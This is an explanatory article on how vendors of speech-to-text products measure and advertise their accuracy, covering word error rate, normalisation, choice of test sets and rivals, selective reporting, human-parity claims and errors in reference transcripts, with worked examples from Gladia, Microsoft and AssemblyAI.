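# How Vendors of AI Speech Products Report Their Own Performance, and Who Checks

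## How speech products are scored, and who does the scoring

Speech recognition, or speech-to-text, is software that turns recorded or live speech into text. Speech synthesis, or text-to-speech, turns text into spoken audio. A voice agent combines the two. It transcribes what a caller says, composes a reply, usually with a language model, and speaks the reply aloud. Companies sell all three mainly as online services. A customer's software sends audio or text to the service through an application programming interface (API), and the customer pays for what it uses. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026) announces a recogniser that costs $0.10 per hour of audio, and lists call centres, meetings, captioning and voice agents among the recogniser's uses.

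Vendors publish performance figures for their own products, and a test that a company designs, runs and publishes itself is called a vendor self-audit. Leaderboard operators test many products side by side. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, runs the Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard, which covered 86 systems from 26 organisations as of March 2026 (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Open ASR Leaderboard*). Academics also run tests. Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues tested eleven services on recordings of university lectures (2023, *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions*). Regulators are mostly involved where the law requires a transcript, and Kuhn and colleagues found their rules vague. The US communications regulator wanted captions to match the spoken words as fully as possible, and the main web accessibility guidelines required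 captions without setting any accuracy level.

An independent audit is a test designed and run by people who neither sell the product nor depend on its seller. Fewer tests meet that definition than one might expect. For example, the Open ASR Leaderboard paper has co-authors from NVIDIA, Mistral AI and OpenAI, which all have models on the board.

### Word error rate

The standard score for speech recognition is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program lays the software's output beside a reference transcript, the human-made text of what the speaker said, and counts the differences:

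WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the reference. Suppose the reference is "the patient takes fifteen milligrams daily" and the software writes "patient takes fifty milligrams daily". It has dropped "the" and put "fifty" for "fifteen". That makes one deletion and one substitution in six words: 2 / 6, or 33%. Two texts can line up in more than one way, so the program uses the alignment that needs the fewest edits, as Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* explains. (Artificial Analysis is a firm that benchmarks AI models and services.)

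The two errors in the example count equally. The missing "the" does no harm, but a nurse who trusts the "fifty" would give more than three times the intended dose. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) makes the same point with the sentence "I was at home". "He was at home", "I was home" and "I was not at home" each contain one error against the original four words, so each scores 25%, though two of them could mislead a police investigation. The three linguists then examined the errors that one open-source recogniser made on the speech of thirteen young British men with regional accents. Of the substitutions, 88.5% lost the original meaning. About a quarter lost it but still made sense and sounded like what the man had said, so a human checker is likely to miss them. The linguists made these judgements themselves, and they caution that a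 lost meaning is not always an important one.

Some testers therefore also report an entity error rate, which is the share of names, numbers, addresses and similar items that a transcript gets wrong. *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues, all at Google, 2021) describes two hypothetical voicemail systems. One has a WER of 3% but garbles every phone number, while the other has a WER of 3.5% and garbles almost none. Hardly any buyer would want the first system, despite its lower WER.

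WER can also exceed 100%, because N counts only the words in the reference and software can add any number of extra words. In *Introducing Solaria-3*, a product announcement by the European vendor Gladia, Ghazaryan (2026) reports that a rival, ElevenLabs, scored 103.4% on a short noisy passage. The passage has 29 words if "didn't" counts as "did not" and "four-year" as two words, so the score corresponds to 30 errors. Ghazaryan took this to mean that the rival "hallucinated more words than were actually spoken". The score alone doesn't show that, because up to 29 of the errors could be substitutions and deletions, which leaves only one word that the software must have added. The announcement does also describe whole invented sentences. WER can exceed 100% across a whole test set too. *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026) reports a WER of 102.15% across 47,160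 reference words.

### What a score depends on

Somebody has to decide what the correct text, or reference transcript, is. Aksënova and colleagues list some of the decisions: whether to write down "uh", whether "wanna" becomes "want to", and whether a time appears as "three thirty" or "3:30". Google Cloud's *Measure and improve speech accuracy* advises customers to match the reference to the transcription conventions of the product under test. That is sensible for a customer tuning one product, but in a comparison of several it would count the other products' conventions as errors. Reference transcripts also contain plain mistakes.

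Normalisation deals with part of this by rewriting the output and the reference into one format before scoring, so that "$20" and "twenty dollars" match. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a nine-word sentence in which the recogniser wrote "analyzed" for "analysed", "isn't" for "is not" and "42" for "forty two". Without normalisation, the WER is 67%. Removing capitals and punctuation reduces it to 56%. The normaliser OpenAI released with its Whisper recogniser also standardises spelling, contractions and numbers, which reduces it to zero. The effect is much smaller over whole test sets, but still big enough to matter between close rivals. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) found that ignoring the format of numbers alone shifts WER by up to 2% and can mislead comparisons.

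The recordings may be public or held out. Anyone can download a public test set, such as LibriSpeech (audiobooks) or VoxPopuli (speeches in the European Parliament), so outsiders can repeat the test, but developers can also train on the recordings. The tester keeps a held-out set from developers so that they cannot train on it. In February, Artificial Analysis (2026) added a held-out set of about 250 minutes of the kind of speech people direct at voice agents. The set makes up half of the firm's overall accuracy score. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) announced private recordings in May. Hugging Face itself uses them to test the models that developers submit. Some private recordings belong to a vendor. Ghazaryan says Gladia relies on its own customers' calls because "it's a lot harder to overfit to audio nobody else has". That is true for Gladia's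 rivals, but Gladia has the audio and could overfit to it.

Accuracy also depends on whether the software transcribes a finished recording (batch mode) or transcribes while the person is still speaking (streaming mode). In batch mode, it can use the end of a sentence to work out the beginning. Kuhn and colleagues measured significantly worse accuracy in streaming in 2023. Streaming services also send provisional text, called partials, before the final version. When Artificial Analysis (2026) scored both in June, most services had reached their final accuracy by the first partial after the speaker stopped. However, one Mistral model had an error rate of 9.6% on that partial and 5.3% on the final text, so a voice agent that responds to the partial would be using the less accurate transcript.

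### One claim from start to finish

In June 2026 Gladia introduced Solaria-3 as "The most accurate speech-to-text model for European languages". The company has published enough detail for readers to trace that claim back to the recordings it is based on.

Gladia's *Speech-to-Text Benchmark Results* covers eight sets of recordings, more than 74 hours in all, one of which consists of the company's own customer calls. Gladia alone chose the sets. Ghazaryan justifies the choice by saying that models with error rates under 4% on LibriSpeech audiobooks can reach 15% on a sales call with a noisy room and a non-native speaker, and that Gladia's customers record sales calls.

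Gladia also chose which rivals to include. It compared its models with eight other providers, though not all of them on every dataset. Speechmatics is missing from the customer call results. Solaria-3 is missing from the unedited version of Earnings22 (company earnings calls) and from a streaming test, where Gladia lists its older model, Solaria-1, instead. Gladia says some of the gaps in its tables are there because data were not yet available.

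Gladia then sent identical files to every service with default settings. Using the defaults was even-handed in one sense, but it was still a choice. Microsoft's new recogniser, for example, accepts up to 10,000 keywords in advance, and a buyer who supplied them might get quite different results. For normalisation, Gladia used its own extension of the Whisper normaliser, which it has made public. It then counted the errors, the only step in which it had no discretion once it had chosen WER as the measure.

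The results were then averaged across test sets. Six services had results on the same four sets. The table gives Gladia's figures in per cent, and the last column is the mean of the three sets other than Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations.

| Service | Switchboard | Common Voice | VoxPopuli | Earnings22 (cleaned) | Mean of four | Mean without Switchboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
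| Gladia Solaria-3 | 33.9 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 12.5 | 5.4 |
| AssemblyAI | 42.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 4.3 |
| Speechmatics | 46.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 15.2 | 4.9 |
| Mistral Voxtral | 48.1 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 7.9 | 15.8 | 5.0 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 55.2 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 7.7 | 17.1 | 4.4 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 49.8 | 7.9 | 3.2 | 12.0 | 18.2 | 7.7 |

Solaria-3 ranks first when Switchboard is included in the mean and fifth of six when it is left out, as Gladia itself points out. In a simple mean, the set with the largest error rates determines the order. Solaria-3 beats ElevenLabs by 21.3 points on Switchboard, which adds 5.3 points to its lead in the mean of four sets. It trails by 1.2 points on VoxPopuli, which reduces that lead by 0.3.

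The Switchboard scores in Gladia's table are oddly high. No service gets below 33%, while Kuhn and colleagues cite a 2020 test in which three big cloud providers scored between 5.1% and 6.8% on the same corpus. A different selection of calls, poorer audio, or different reference transcripts could explain the gap. Gladia doesn't explain it on its results page, although the ranking depends on this dataset.

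Finally, the vendor is again free to choose the headline. In its Solaria-3 announcement, Gladia publishes rivals' scores on its customer calls only for English. For French, German, Spanish and Italian calls, it compares Solaria-3 only with its own Solaria-1. Solaria-3 comes sixth of nine entries on one of the two multilingual public test sets in the results and last of seven on the other. The figures therefore support a claim about English business calls and phone conversations, which is roughly what Gladia claims in the announcement's first paragraph, but they don't support the title.

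Other vendors' headline claims vary in precision. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) repeats its title's claim with "in the world" added, and cites first place across 60 languages on FLEURS, a multilingual set of sentences read aloud. Cohere claims the lowest English WER of any open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0* (2026) claims first place among 32 streaming models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which readers can look up.

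Results from before 2024 suggest how much these choices can matter. Kuhn and colleagues collected 15 earlier tests, some of a single service, and found nine different winners. Five of the 15 were comparisons that vendors had published on their websites or in white papers, and in all five the vendor's own product came first.

### Favourable tests, selective reporting, training on the test and false figures

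Five wins out of five could have several causes, some more blameworthy than others. The least blameworthy is an honest choice of a relevant test. A company that builds for call centres ought to test on calls. Google Cloud tells its customers to test on a random sample of 30 minutes to three hours of their own audio. Ghazaryan explains why Gladia chose its recordings and devotes a section to the material on which the older model still wins. A buyer with clean, read-aloud audio can see from that section that Solaria-3 is the wrong product.

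Selective reporting, or benchmark cherrypicking, means publishing the tests, metrics or comparisons that favour a product and leaving out those that do not. Every published number can still be correct. The clearest documented case comes from chatbots. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers, let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same site.) If 27 equally good versions were scored with some random error, the highest score would be about two standard deviations above their true level by chance. Outsiders who see only that score cannot correct for this.

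Speechmatics reported that it was the most accurate vendor in 93.73% of comparisons on FLEURS, but chose not to publish the full results because, it said, judging a speech product takes more nuance than that test allows. It may well be right, but readers have to take the 93.73% figure on trust.

A score can be misleading even when the vendor reports everything, because the model may have been trained on the test recordings or their transcripts. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "benchmark optimisation" for gains that come from the quirks of a particular test and do not carry over to other speech. A developer can produce such gains without intending to cheat.

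A figure is false if the test did not produce it or if it came from a different product. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Each score may have been real, but presenting them all as one model's scores was false. Outsiders can catch false figures by rerunning the test, which is a good reason to value vendors that publish their methods. Gladia has released its testing framework and its normaliser, and its averages follow from its tables. But outsiders cannot learn from a rerun which other tests a company tried and left out.

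## Choosing the recordings and what the product is compared with

The choice of recordings can affect an error rate more than the choice of product. AssemblyAI's *Pre-recorded speech recognition, measured against the field* (2026) compares 15 systems, two of them AssemblyAI's own, and reports the results for each set of recordings separately. The table shows the word error rates, in per cent, of two of the systems on different kinds of English.

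| Kind of audio (test set) | AssemblyAI-STT-3.7 | OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clear recordings (LibriSpeech clean) | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Volunteers reading sentences (Common Voice) | 3.9 | 8.3 |
| Read English, British accents | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Read English, Indian accents | 5.3 | 16.8 |
| Read English, Spanish accents | 9.3 | 12.8 |
| Company earnings calls (Earnings-22) | 5.6 | 10.1 |
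| Company earnings calls (full Earnings-22 set) | 10.8 | 14.7 |
| Meetings, headset microphones (AMI) | 8.2 | 36.9 |
| Long interviews in African American English (CORAAL) | 12.9 | 20.0 |

AssemblyAI's model makes eight times as many errors per word on the long interviews as on the audiobooks. The products differ much less from each other, with the 15 systems' average error rates ranging from 5.0% to 9.8% on one group of ten English test sets. The ranking also changes with the audio. OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe ties for second place on the audiobooks but comes last on the meetings, so a competitor could make its own product look better against OpenAI's by testing on meetings.

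Two companies can report different error rates for the same model on test sets with the same name. Superwhisper (2026), which makes a dictation app, measured Deepgram's Nova-3 at 4.8% on the harder LibriSpeech recordings, 11.3% on AMI meetings and 9.8% on Earnings-22. AssemblyAI measured it at 6.5%, 17.1% and 12.0%. The companies may have used different parts of the sets, different microphones or different settings. A reader who compared Superwhisper's meeting score for Nova-3 with AssemblyAI's score for its own previous model (12.8%) would think Nova-3 was the better product, although it did more than four points worse than that model in AssemblyAI's test.

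A vendor can also group its test sets in several ways. AssemblyAI's documentation gives AssemblyAI-STT-3.7 a mean English error rate of 4.7%, while the company's benchmark page gives 5.2% for one group of English sets and 6.5% for another. All three figures can be correct, since each may average different sets. Srivastav and colleagues concluded from earlier comparisons that no single dataset is sufficient and that no model is best at everything.

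### Microsoft's claims for MAI-Transcribe

On 2 April 2026, Microsoft AI's *State of the Art Speech Recognition with MAI-Transcribe-1* (2026) introduced MAI-Transcribe-1 as "the most accurate transcription model in the world across 25 languages". The evidence was a comparison on FLEURS with four other models: Scribe v2 from ElevenLabs, Whisper-large-v3 and GPT-Transcribe from OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google. Microsoft's model had the lowest error rate, averaging 3.8% according to *Microsoft Debuts MAI-Transcribe-1* (2026) in the newsletter The AI Economy.

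That same day, Artificial Analysis' *MAI-Transcribe-1* (2026) ranked the model fourth on the firm's own leaderboard, with an error rate of 3.0%. Scribe v2 had 2.3%, and Mistral's Voxtral Small and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 2.9% each.

Both rankings can be right, but the explanation differs among the three rivals. Scribe v2, which Microsoft tested, lost to MAI-Transcribe-1 on FLEURS but won on the other test because the recordings and scoring were different. Microsoft's published comparison left out Voxtral Small and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so readers can't tell whether they would have done better or worse than MAI-Transcribe-1 on FLEURS. The Google model it included was Flash-Lite, which is smaller and cheaper than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

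The record of which models were compared is also slightly inconsistent. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-1 Model Card* (2026) names the Google model as "Gemini 3.1 Flash", without the "Lite", and so does the newsletter. The card also gives the number of languages as 25 but lists 24. These are probably slips, but readers can't assess a claim to have beaten a rival without knowing which model was tested.

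FLEURS is an unusual test for a product meant for phone lines and busy streets. It contains about 12 hours of speech in each of 102 languages (Conneau, Ma and colleagues, *FLEURS*, 2022). It is built on a machine-translation benchmark, so speakers of every language read translations of the same sentences. According to *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models* (2024), three paid native speakers recorded each sentence, other paid workers checked the recordings, and the average clip lasts 12 seconds. This makes FLEURS good for comparing many languages under similar conditions. But because the speakers are reading, the recordings don't include people interrupting, talking over each other or hesitating over an account number. For noisy conditions, Microsoft AI offered sample transcripts from a café, an office and a concert, but no error rates.

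The leaderboard, by contrast, tests only English, one of Microsoft's 25 languages. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), it used about eight hours of audio from scripted prompts for voice agents, parliamentary speeches and earnings calls. Fourth place on the leaderboard doesn't refute a claim about the average of 25 languages, but the model could rank first on FLEURS without being the best on English earnings calls.

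Microsoft's evidence therefore supports a much narrower claim, that its model had the lowest average error rate of five models on read sentences in 25 languages. Microsoft's chart, reproduced in The Decoder's *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-1 runs 2.5x faster than its predecessor*, shows the model ahead in most of those languages but not all. A buyer who needs only one language should therefore look at that language's column.

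Microsoft made similar claims for the next two versions. In June, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026) called the new version the most accurate multilingual model, on the strength of FLEURS results in 43 languages, and reported third place on Artificial Analysis. The September headline, which calls MAI-Transcribe-2 the most accurate in the world, names neither the languages nor the test. In the text below it, Microsoft AI reports not only the first place on FLEURS, with an average of 5.2% across 60 languages, but also second place on Artificial Analysis. So the company's own post cites a test on which another model was more accurate. ("Cheapest", also in the headline, relies on an introductory price that runs until the end of the year.)

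Microsoft's average error rate on FLEURS rose from 3.8% in April to 5.2% in September, after the company added 35 languages. Recognisers make more errors in some languages than in others, so the rise doesn't mean that the model got worse. For the same reason, neither average is comparable with another vendor's FLEURS average over a different list of languages.

On its product page, *MAI Transcribe 2*, Microsoft AI claims "# 1 On leaderboards" and names two multilingual benchmarks, FLEURS and DAI-ASR-I18N. Microsoft describes the FLEURS results as its own evaluations in its September post, although "leaderboards" suggests that somebody else ran the test.

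Alibaba published a multilingual recogniser in the same month. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (Qwen-Audio ASR Team, 2026) reports the lowest average error rates on the multilingual sets GigaSpeechBench and Common Voice 15, and calls the recogniser's FLEURS results competitive. If each company had published only its best multilingual set, both would have ranked first. Because Alibaba reported all three sets, its readers can at least see that the lead depends on the set.

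### Test sets that only the vendor holds

Many vendors avoid public test sets and record or collect their own. *Independent speech-to-text benchmarks for voice agents* (Lange, 2026), an AssemblyAI article, reports a test on 12,460 English "voice-agent calls". AssemblyAI's new streaming model had the lowest word error rate of 26 models, 4.53%, and the lowest entity error rate, 13.2%. Lange adds that the test "isn't independent" and points readers to the full method.

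AssemblyAI describes the 12,460 items as clips in which real speakers perform scripted caller scenarios, at three levels of background noise. Using scripts lets the company make sure that the set contains enough street addresses and email addresses, and that speakers with different accents face similar tasks. But people following a script don't lose their place or change their minds as real callers do, unless the script includes it.

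In March 2025, Soniox (2025) tested itself and nine other providers on YouTube videos in 60 languages, with 45 to 70 minutes of audio per language. People wrote the reference transcripts and reviewed them twice. Soniox reported that it was the most accurate in most languages "by a significant margin". In English its error rate was 6.5%, and the next best providers had error rates of 9.3%.

An hour of speech at 150 words a minute contains 9,000 words. If errors fell at random, a true error rate of 10% would produce a measured rate within about 0.6 percentage points of that 95% of the time. But errors bunch up in videos with a mumbling speaker or loud music, and an hour may hold only a few videos. Whoever picks them therefore has a lot of influence on the result, even without meaning to. Soniox describes the videos only as covering diverse accents, topics and recording conditions.

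Vendors have good reasons to use a private test set. A company that sells to call centres can test its product on names, phone numbers and short replies, which are rare in audiobooks. Rivals cannot have trained on recordings they have never had, although the vendor itself could have, as Gladia could have with its customer calls. A vendor that collects its training and test data in the same way gains an advantage even if no recording appears in both.

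However, outsiders cannot repeat the test. They can listen to a few published samples of AssemblyAI's caller recordings but must take the rest on trust, including the reference transcripts and the decisions about which clips to keep.

Outside tests help, but they don't always agree. Lange reports that AssemblyAI's new voice-agent model came first for US English among streaming models on Voice Arena, a leaderboard with private conversations. On Artificial Analysis' streaming leaderboard, the same model was 11th of 54 in November, and 22nd on the earnings calls alone. AssemblyAI reprints those rankings on its benchmark page, but Lange leaves them out of the collection of independent results. AssemblyAI's in-house result may well hold for calls like the ones it recorded, but it clearly doesn't hold for English speech in general.

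### Which rivals, and in which version

Lange's article also gives a good example of how the choice of rivals can affect a comparison. It reports results from an open test by Pipecat, a project of the company Daily. The test uses 1,000 short clips and counts only errors that would change the meaning for a language model. In Lange's table, AssemblyAI's older Universal-3.5 Pro comes first with an error rate of 0.95%, followed by AWS Transcribe with 1.35%. Pipecat treats gaps of less than about 0.25 percentage points among the best services as within the margin of error, and Lange notes that every gap in the table is wider than that.

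The full Pipecat table, which AssemblyAI reprints elsewhere, has 25 rows. Models from Soniox, Meta and xAI did better than Universal-3.5 Pro, scoring 0.71% to 0.79%. Six more, from Speechmatics, Microsoft, Cartesia and Soniox, scored 0.96% to 1.13%, too close to Universal-3.5 Pro to rank against it. Lange's table leaves out all nine, though the article mentions Speechmatics and Microsoft's Azure in the paragraph on speed, where they are slower. Every number in the article is accurate, and Lange doesn't explain the choice of the six rivals in the table. But a reader would conclude that Universal-3.5 Pro was clearly ahead of its rivals, when it was fifth and roughly level with six others.

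A comparison can include every important company and still leave out their most accurate products. AssemblyAI's own streaming comparison includes Zoom and Microsoft, but not the Zoom and Microsoft models that rank first and second on the outside leaderboard from Artificial Analysis. Microsoft's entry is Azure Realtime STT, which ranks 40th of 54 on that leaderboard with an error rate of 5.25%, compared with 2.51% for Microsoft's newer MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming. Cartesia's entry, Ink-Whisper, comes last of 26 on AssemblyAI's entity test, although Cartesia also sells Ink-2, which ranks eighth on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The newer products may have come out too late for AssemblyAI's runs, which began in August.

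Older models stay in these tables for a long time. Soniox used Whisper large-v3 to represent OpenAI in March 2025, and Microsoft AI still listed it among the "leading models" it beat in September 2026. The Qwen-Audio team named Gemini 3.1 Pro as a leading rival in its abstract in the same month that Microsoft compared itself with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. Some delay is unavoidable because a test takes weeks to run and write up. A comparison with a widely used old model can be useful, but it can't support a claim to be the "most accurate in the world".

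Sometimes one company's column mixes several models. Soniox's test used AssemblyAI's "best" model for the languages that model supported and "nano" for the rest. AssemblyAI's error rate was 10.6% in Dutch and 35.6% in Danish, probably because the model changed. This was arguably fair, because a customer who needed Danish from AssemblyAI would have had to use "nano" too. Soniox also read the transcripts behind the very high error rates and found that they really were poor. But an average of AssemblyAI's column would combine results from two different products.

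### Default settings and language hints

Many recognisers accept a list of expected words, such as product names or customers' names. A test that runs every product on its default settings, as Gladia's did, leaves these lists out. Microsoft AI says such lists reduced the error rate of MAI-Transcribe-1.5 on FLEURS by up to 30%. That reduction is larger than many of the gaps between leading products.

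In its test on the caller recordings, AssemblyAI gave its two newest models a list of up to 50 words for each call and ran all the other models on their default settings. Each list included the names, organisations, products and technical terms that the speaker was going to say, which AssemblyAI had taken from the reference transcript, along with some common filler words. One of the two models also received the voice agent's side of the conversation and a short summary of the topic.

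With its word list, AssemblyAI's voice-agent model got 11.1% of entities wrong, compared with 15.2% for its closest rival, from Soniox. Lange's figure for the AssemblyAI model was 13.2%, apparently without the list, which would cut its lead from about four points to two. A real customer could supply some of the right words, perhaps from an appointment book, but couldn't know exactly which ones each caller would use. AssemblyAI discloses all of this beside the table and says that competitors "may do better tuned". A fairer test would have given the same list to every product that accepts one.

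The language setting matters just as much. A tester can set the software to English or let it detect the language. A recogniser that has to detect the language may mistake accented English for another language and produce a useless transcript. AssemblyAI let most products detect the language in its test of finished recordings but set it in advance in its streaming test. On English with an Indian accent, GPT-4o Transcribe had an error rate of 16.8% when it had to detect the language and 7.2% when the language was set.

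Only one of the two runs was streaming, but streaming normally makes recognition harder, so it is unlikely to explain an improvement. On British accents, where the model is less likely to guess the wrong language, GPT-4o Transcribe did slightly worse in streaming, with an error rate of 6.8% against 5.7%. Wrong guesses about the language are therefore the most likely explanation for the high error rate on Indian accents. AssemblyAI's own models scored 5.3% and 5.2% on Indian accents, so guessing the language added almost no errors for AssemblyAI but accounted for more than half of OpenAI's.

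The right setting depends on the customer. A travel company whose callers might speak any of ten languages needs a product that can detect which one they are speaking. A hospital in Leeds that knows it wants English can fix the language, so the 16.8% is irrelevant to it. In the same comparison, AssemblyAI made an exception for Cohere's model, which shares the lowest average on one group of English sets, and fixed its language. The table labels Cohere's entry "language pinned", so readers can allow for the difference.

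### How easily a vendor can come first somewhere

With enough tests to choose from, an average product will often win one. Suppose five vendors sell equally good products, so each has a one in five chance of coming first on any test, and suppose there are eight independent tests. A given vendor fails to win a particular test with probability 4/5 and fails to win any of them with probability (4/5)^8, or about 17%. The chance of at least one first place is therefore

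1 − (4/5)^8 ≈ 83%

On average, about four of the five vendors could truthfully announce that they came first on at least one test, so a reader who saw only the announcements would think that each of the four led the market.

By the same calculation, a single win is weak evidence of quality. Suppose one vendor is much better than the other four and wins each test with probability 40% instead of 20%. Its chance of at least one first place in eight tests is 1 − (3/5)^8, or 98%, compared with 83% for an average vendor, so the announcement of a win hardly helps a buyer tell them apart. Five or more wins out of eight would be far more informative, because the better vendor is about 17 times as likely to achieve that (17% against 1%). But buyers can only interpret a count of wins if they know how many tests there were.

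Real tests are not independent, which lowers the 83%. If all eight tests always had the same winner, a given vendor's chance would be 20%. If they fell into three unrelated groups, with the same winner throughout each group, it would be 1 − (4/5)^3, or 49%. Speech tests overlap a good deal. Three of the leaderboards that AssemblyAI reprints use clips from Pipecat. One is Pipecat's own, and the other two belong to Coval and Cekura, companies that sell tools for testing voice agents. A model that suits those clips has an advantage on all three.

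Cekura also tested the models on eight recordings from four real phone conversations. In Cekura's October results, AssemblyAI's Universal-3.6 Pro came first of 19 on the short clips but 14th on the real conversations, where a model from Reson8 came first. That is a large drop, though eight recordings are too few to draw firm conclusions from.

Other features of the market raise the probability again. A vendor can pick a language, an accent, a price range or a measure of speed, and each combination is another chance to win. Leaderboards that update continuously offer a new chance every week, though each week's results are closely related to the next week's. AssemblyAI announced in July 2026 that it was first on Coval's leaderboard. In September, Baseten, which hosts open models, said it was at the top of Coval's early-access results on a combination of accuracy and speed. By late November,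 a Zoom model had the lowest error rate there. Zoom also led Artificial Analysis' streaming ranking then, while Soniox led Pipecat's.

Staff who announce good results and say nothing about ordinary ones will produce this pattern even if the marketing department isn't trying to hide anything.

### Human transcribers as the rival

Vendors sometimes compare their products with human transcribers. In the best-known case, from October 2016, Microsoft researchers reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that their system had matched professional transcribers on telephone speech. They tested it on two sets of recordings from a standard US government evaluation, Switchboard (conversations between strangers) and CallHome (calls between friends and relatives).

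To measure human performance, the researchers sent the audio through Microsoft's usual transcription service, where one worker typed each transcript and another corrected it. The workers' error rates were 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, and the system's were 5.8% and 11.0%, as *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) recounts. The claim depended on these margins of 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points, and on whether the workers were a fair standard for people in general.

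IBM's researchers doubted that machines had matched human transcribers, so they ordered new human transcripts of the same recordings. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) reports that the best of these transcripts had a word error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. The paper concludes that human parity was within reach on Switchboard but had not been achieved, and calls it "a distant dream" on CallHome. It also points out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appeared in the usual training data, so systems trained on that data were being tested mostly on familiar voices.

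The human error rate varied so much because it depends on how carefully people work. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites an earlier study in which very careful transcribers made 4.1% to 4.5% errors on phone conversations and quick ones made 9.6%. It also traces an old, often repeated figure of 4% for Switchboard to a "personal communication". A company that wants its software to beat people can therefore pay for quick transcription. Microsoft's researchers had a defensible reason for their choice, because they wanted to know how professionals perform in ordinary work. They also gave the workers the same short, single-speaker segments as the machine, which made the comparison even but removed the context that people use to understand a conversation.

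A deeper problem is that people also write the reference transcripts, and casual speech has no other source of correct text. When a professional's transcript differs from the reference, either transcriber may have misheard, but the difference always counts as the professional's error.

People and a machine can have equal error rates but make different kinds of errors. Stolcke and Droppo, who had worked on Microsoft's parity project, checked for this in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017). The most common errors of people and machine largely overlapped. The notable exception was that the machine tended to confuse "uh" with "uhhuh". People seldom did, presumably because speakers use "uh" to show they are still thinking and "uhhuh" to tell the other person to go on.

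Parity on phone conversations did not carry over to other speech. An article in the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) collects later results, including error rates of 14% to 18% for five major services on podcasts in 2020 and 10% to 14% for cloud vendors on YouTube clips in 2022. These figures are too old to describe current products, but they show that the headlines of 2016 were a poor guide to the products of the following years.

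Claims of human parity returned to marketing in 2026. Coval's leaderboard plots accuracy against speed and marks a "Human Parity Zone" for models that match people on both. The zone's accuracy standard is the 2% to 4% error rate that professional transcribers are said to have "under optimal conditions". In a July AssemblyAI article, Foster (2026) announced that the company's Universal-3.5 Pro was the only model in the zone, with an error rate of 3.40%, the lowest of 29 models.

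The human and machine error rates come from different audio. According to Foster, the models' scores came from a selection of LibriSpeech audiobooks and 897 clips of people talking spontaneously to voice agents, with many fragments and interruptions. The human range is a general figure for good conditions, and Foster mentions no test in which people transcribed the clips. Microsoft's 2016 comparison was better in this respect. People might well make more than 4% errors on the spontaneous clips, in which case AssemblyAI's model would compare better with them than it does with the general range. Finding out would require having people transcribe the clips.

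The result also depends on where the limit is set. A transcriber who makes 2% errors makes about 40% fewer than the AssemblyAI model did, so the model had matched only the less accurate end of the human range. No model would have qualified with a limit of 3%, while a limit of 4.5% would have let models from Google, Inworld and Speechmatics meet the accuracy standard too. Five months earlier, Coval's own *Best Speech-to-Text Providers in 2026* (2026) had warned buyers about this kind of comparison. It lists the baselines that can make a vendor's figures misleading: the product's previous version, the weakest competitor, and "Human transcription (subjective)".

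By November, Coval had changed the recordings, corrected reference transcripts and stopped counting differences in format as errors. Universal-3.5 Pro's error rate fell from 3.40% to 1.52%, but the model dropped from first place to fifth. AssemblyAI's reprint of the results shows 24 of 31 systems below 4% and eight below 2%, which is better than the best human figure in the zone. A model had also written the reference transcripts for the voice-agent clips, so a person who correctly heard a word that the model had missed would be marked wrong.

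## Choosing the reference transcript, the metric and the average

After choosing its recordings and rivals, a vendor has to decide what text counts as correct, which mistakes to count and how to average the results. Any of these decisions can change an error rate by several points, even when the software's output stays the same.

### Mistakes in the reference transcript

When the reference transcript is wrong, a recogniser that transcribes the speech correctly is marked wrong. In VoxPopuli, the set of European Parliament speeches, the reference for one sentence originally ended with "strategically important third counties". The speaker had said "third countries", the EU's term for countries outside the Union. The reference also had "the AFET opinion" where the speaker said "the opinion of AFET" (the Parliament's foreign affairs committee). Against this 23-word reference, a perfect transcript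 would have scored four errors, one for "countries" and three for the rearranged phrase, which is an error rate of 17%. A transcript that was perfect except for "counties" would have had a lower error rate, 13%.

Artificial Analysis corrected this sentence when it checked the transcripts of VoxPopuli and Earnings22 by hand, and published the new versions in February 2026. With the corrections, the average WER of the models it tested fell by 3.5 percentage points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 on Earnings22. These are large changes for tests on which the best models differ by a few tenths of a point. The WER of Mistral's Voxtral Small fell by 4.6 points to 1.8% on VoxPopuli, so roughly 70% of its apparent errors had come from the reference transcript.

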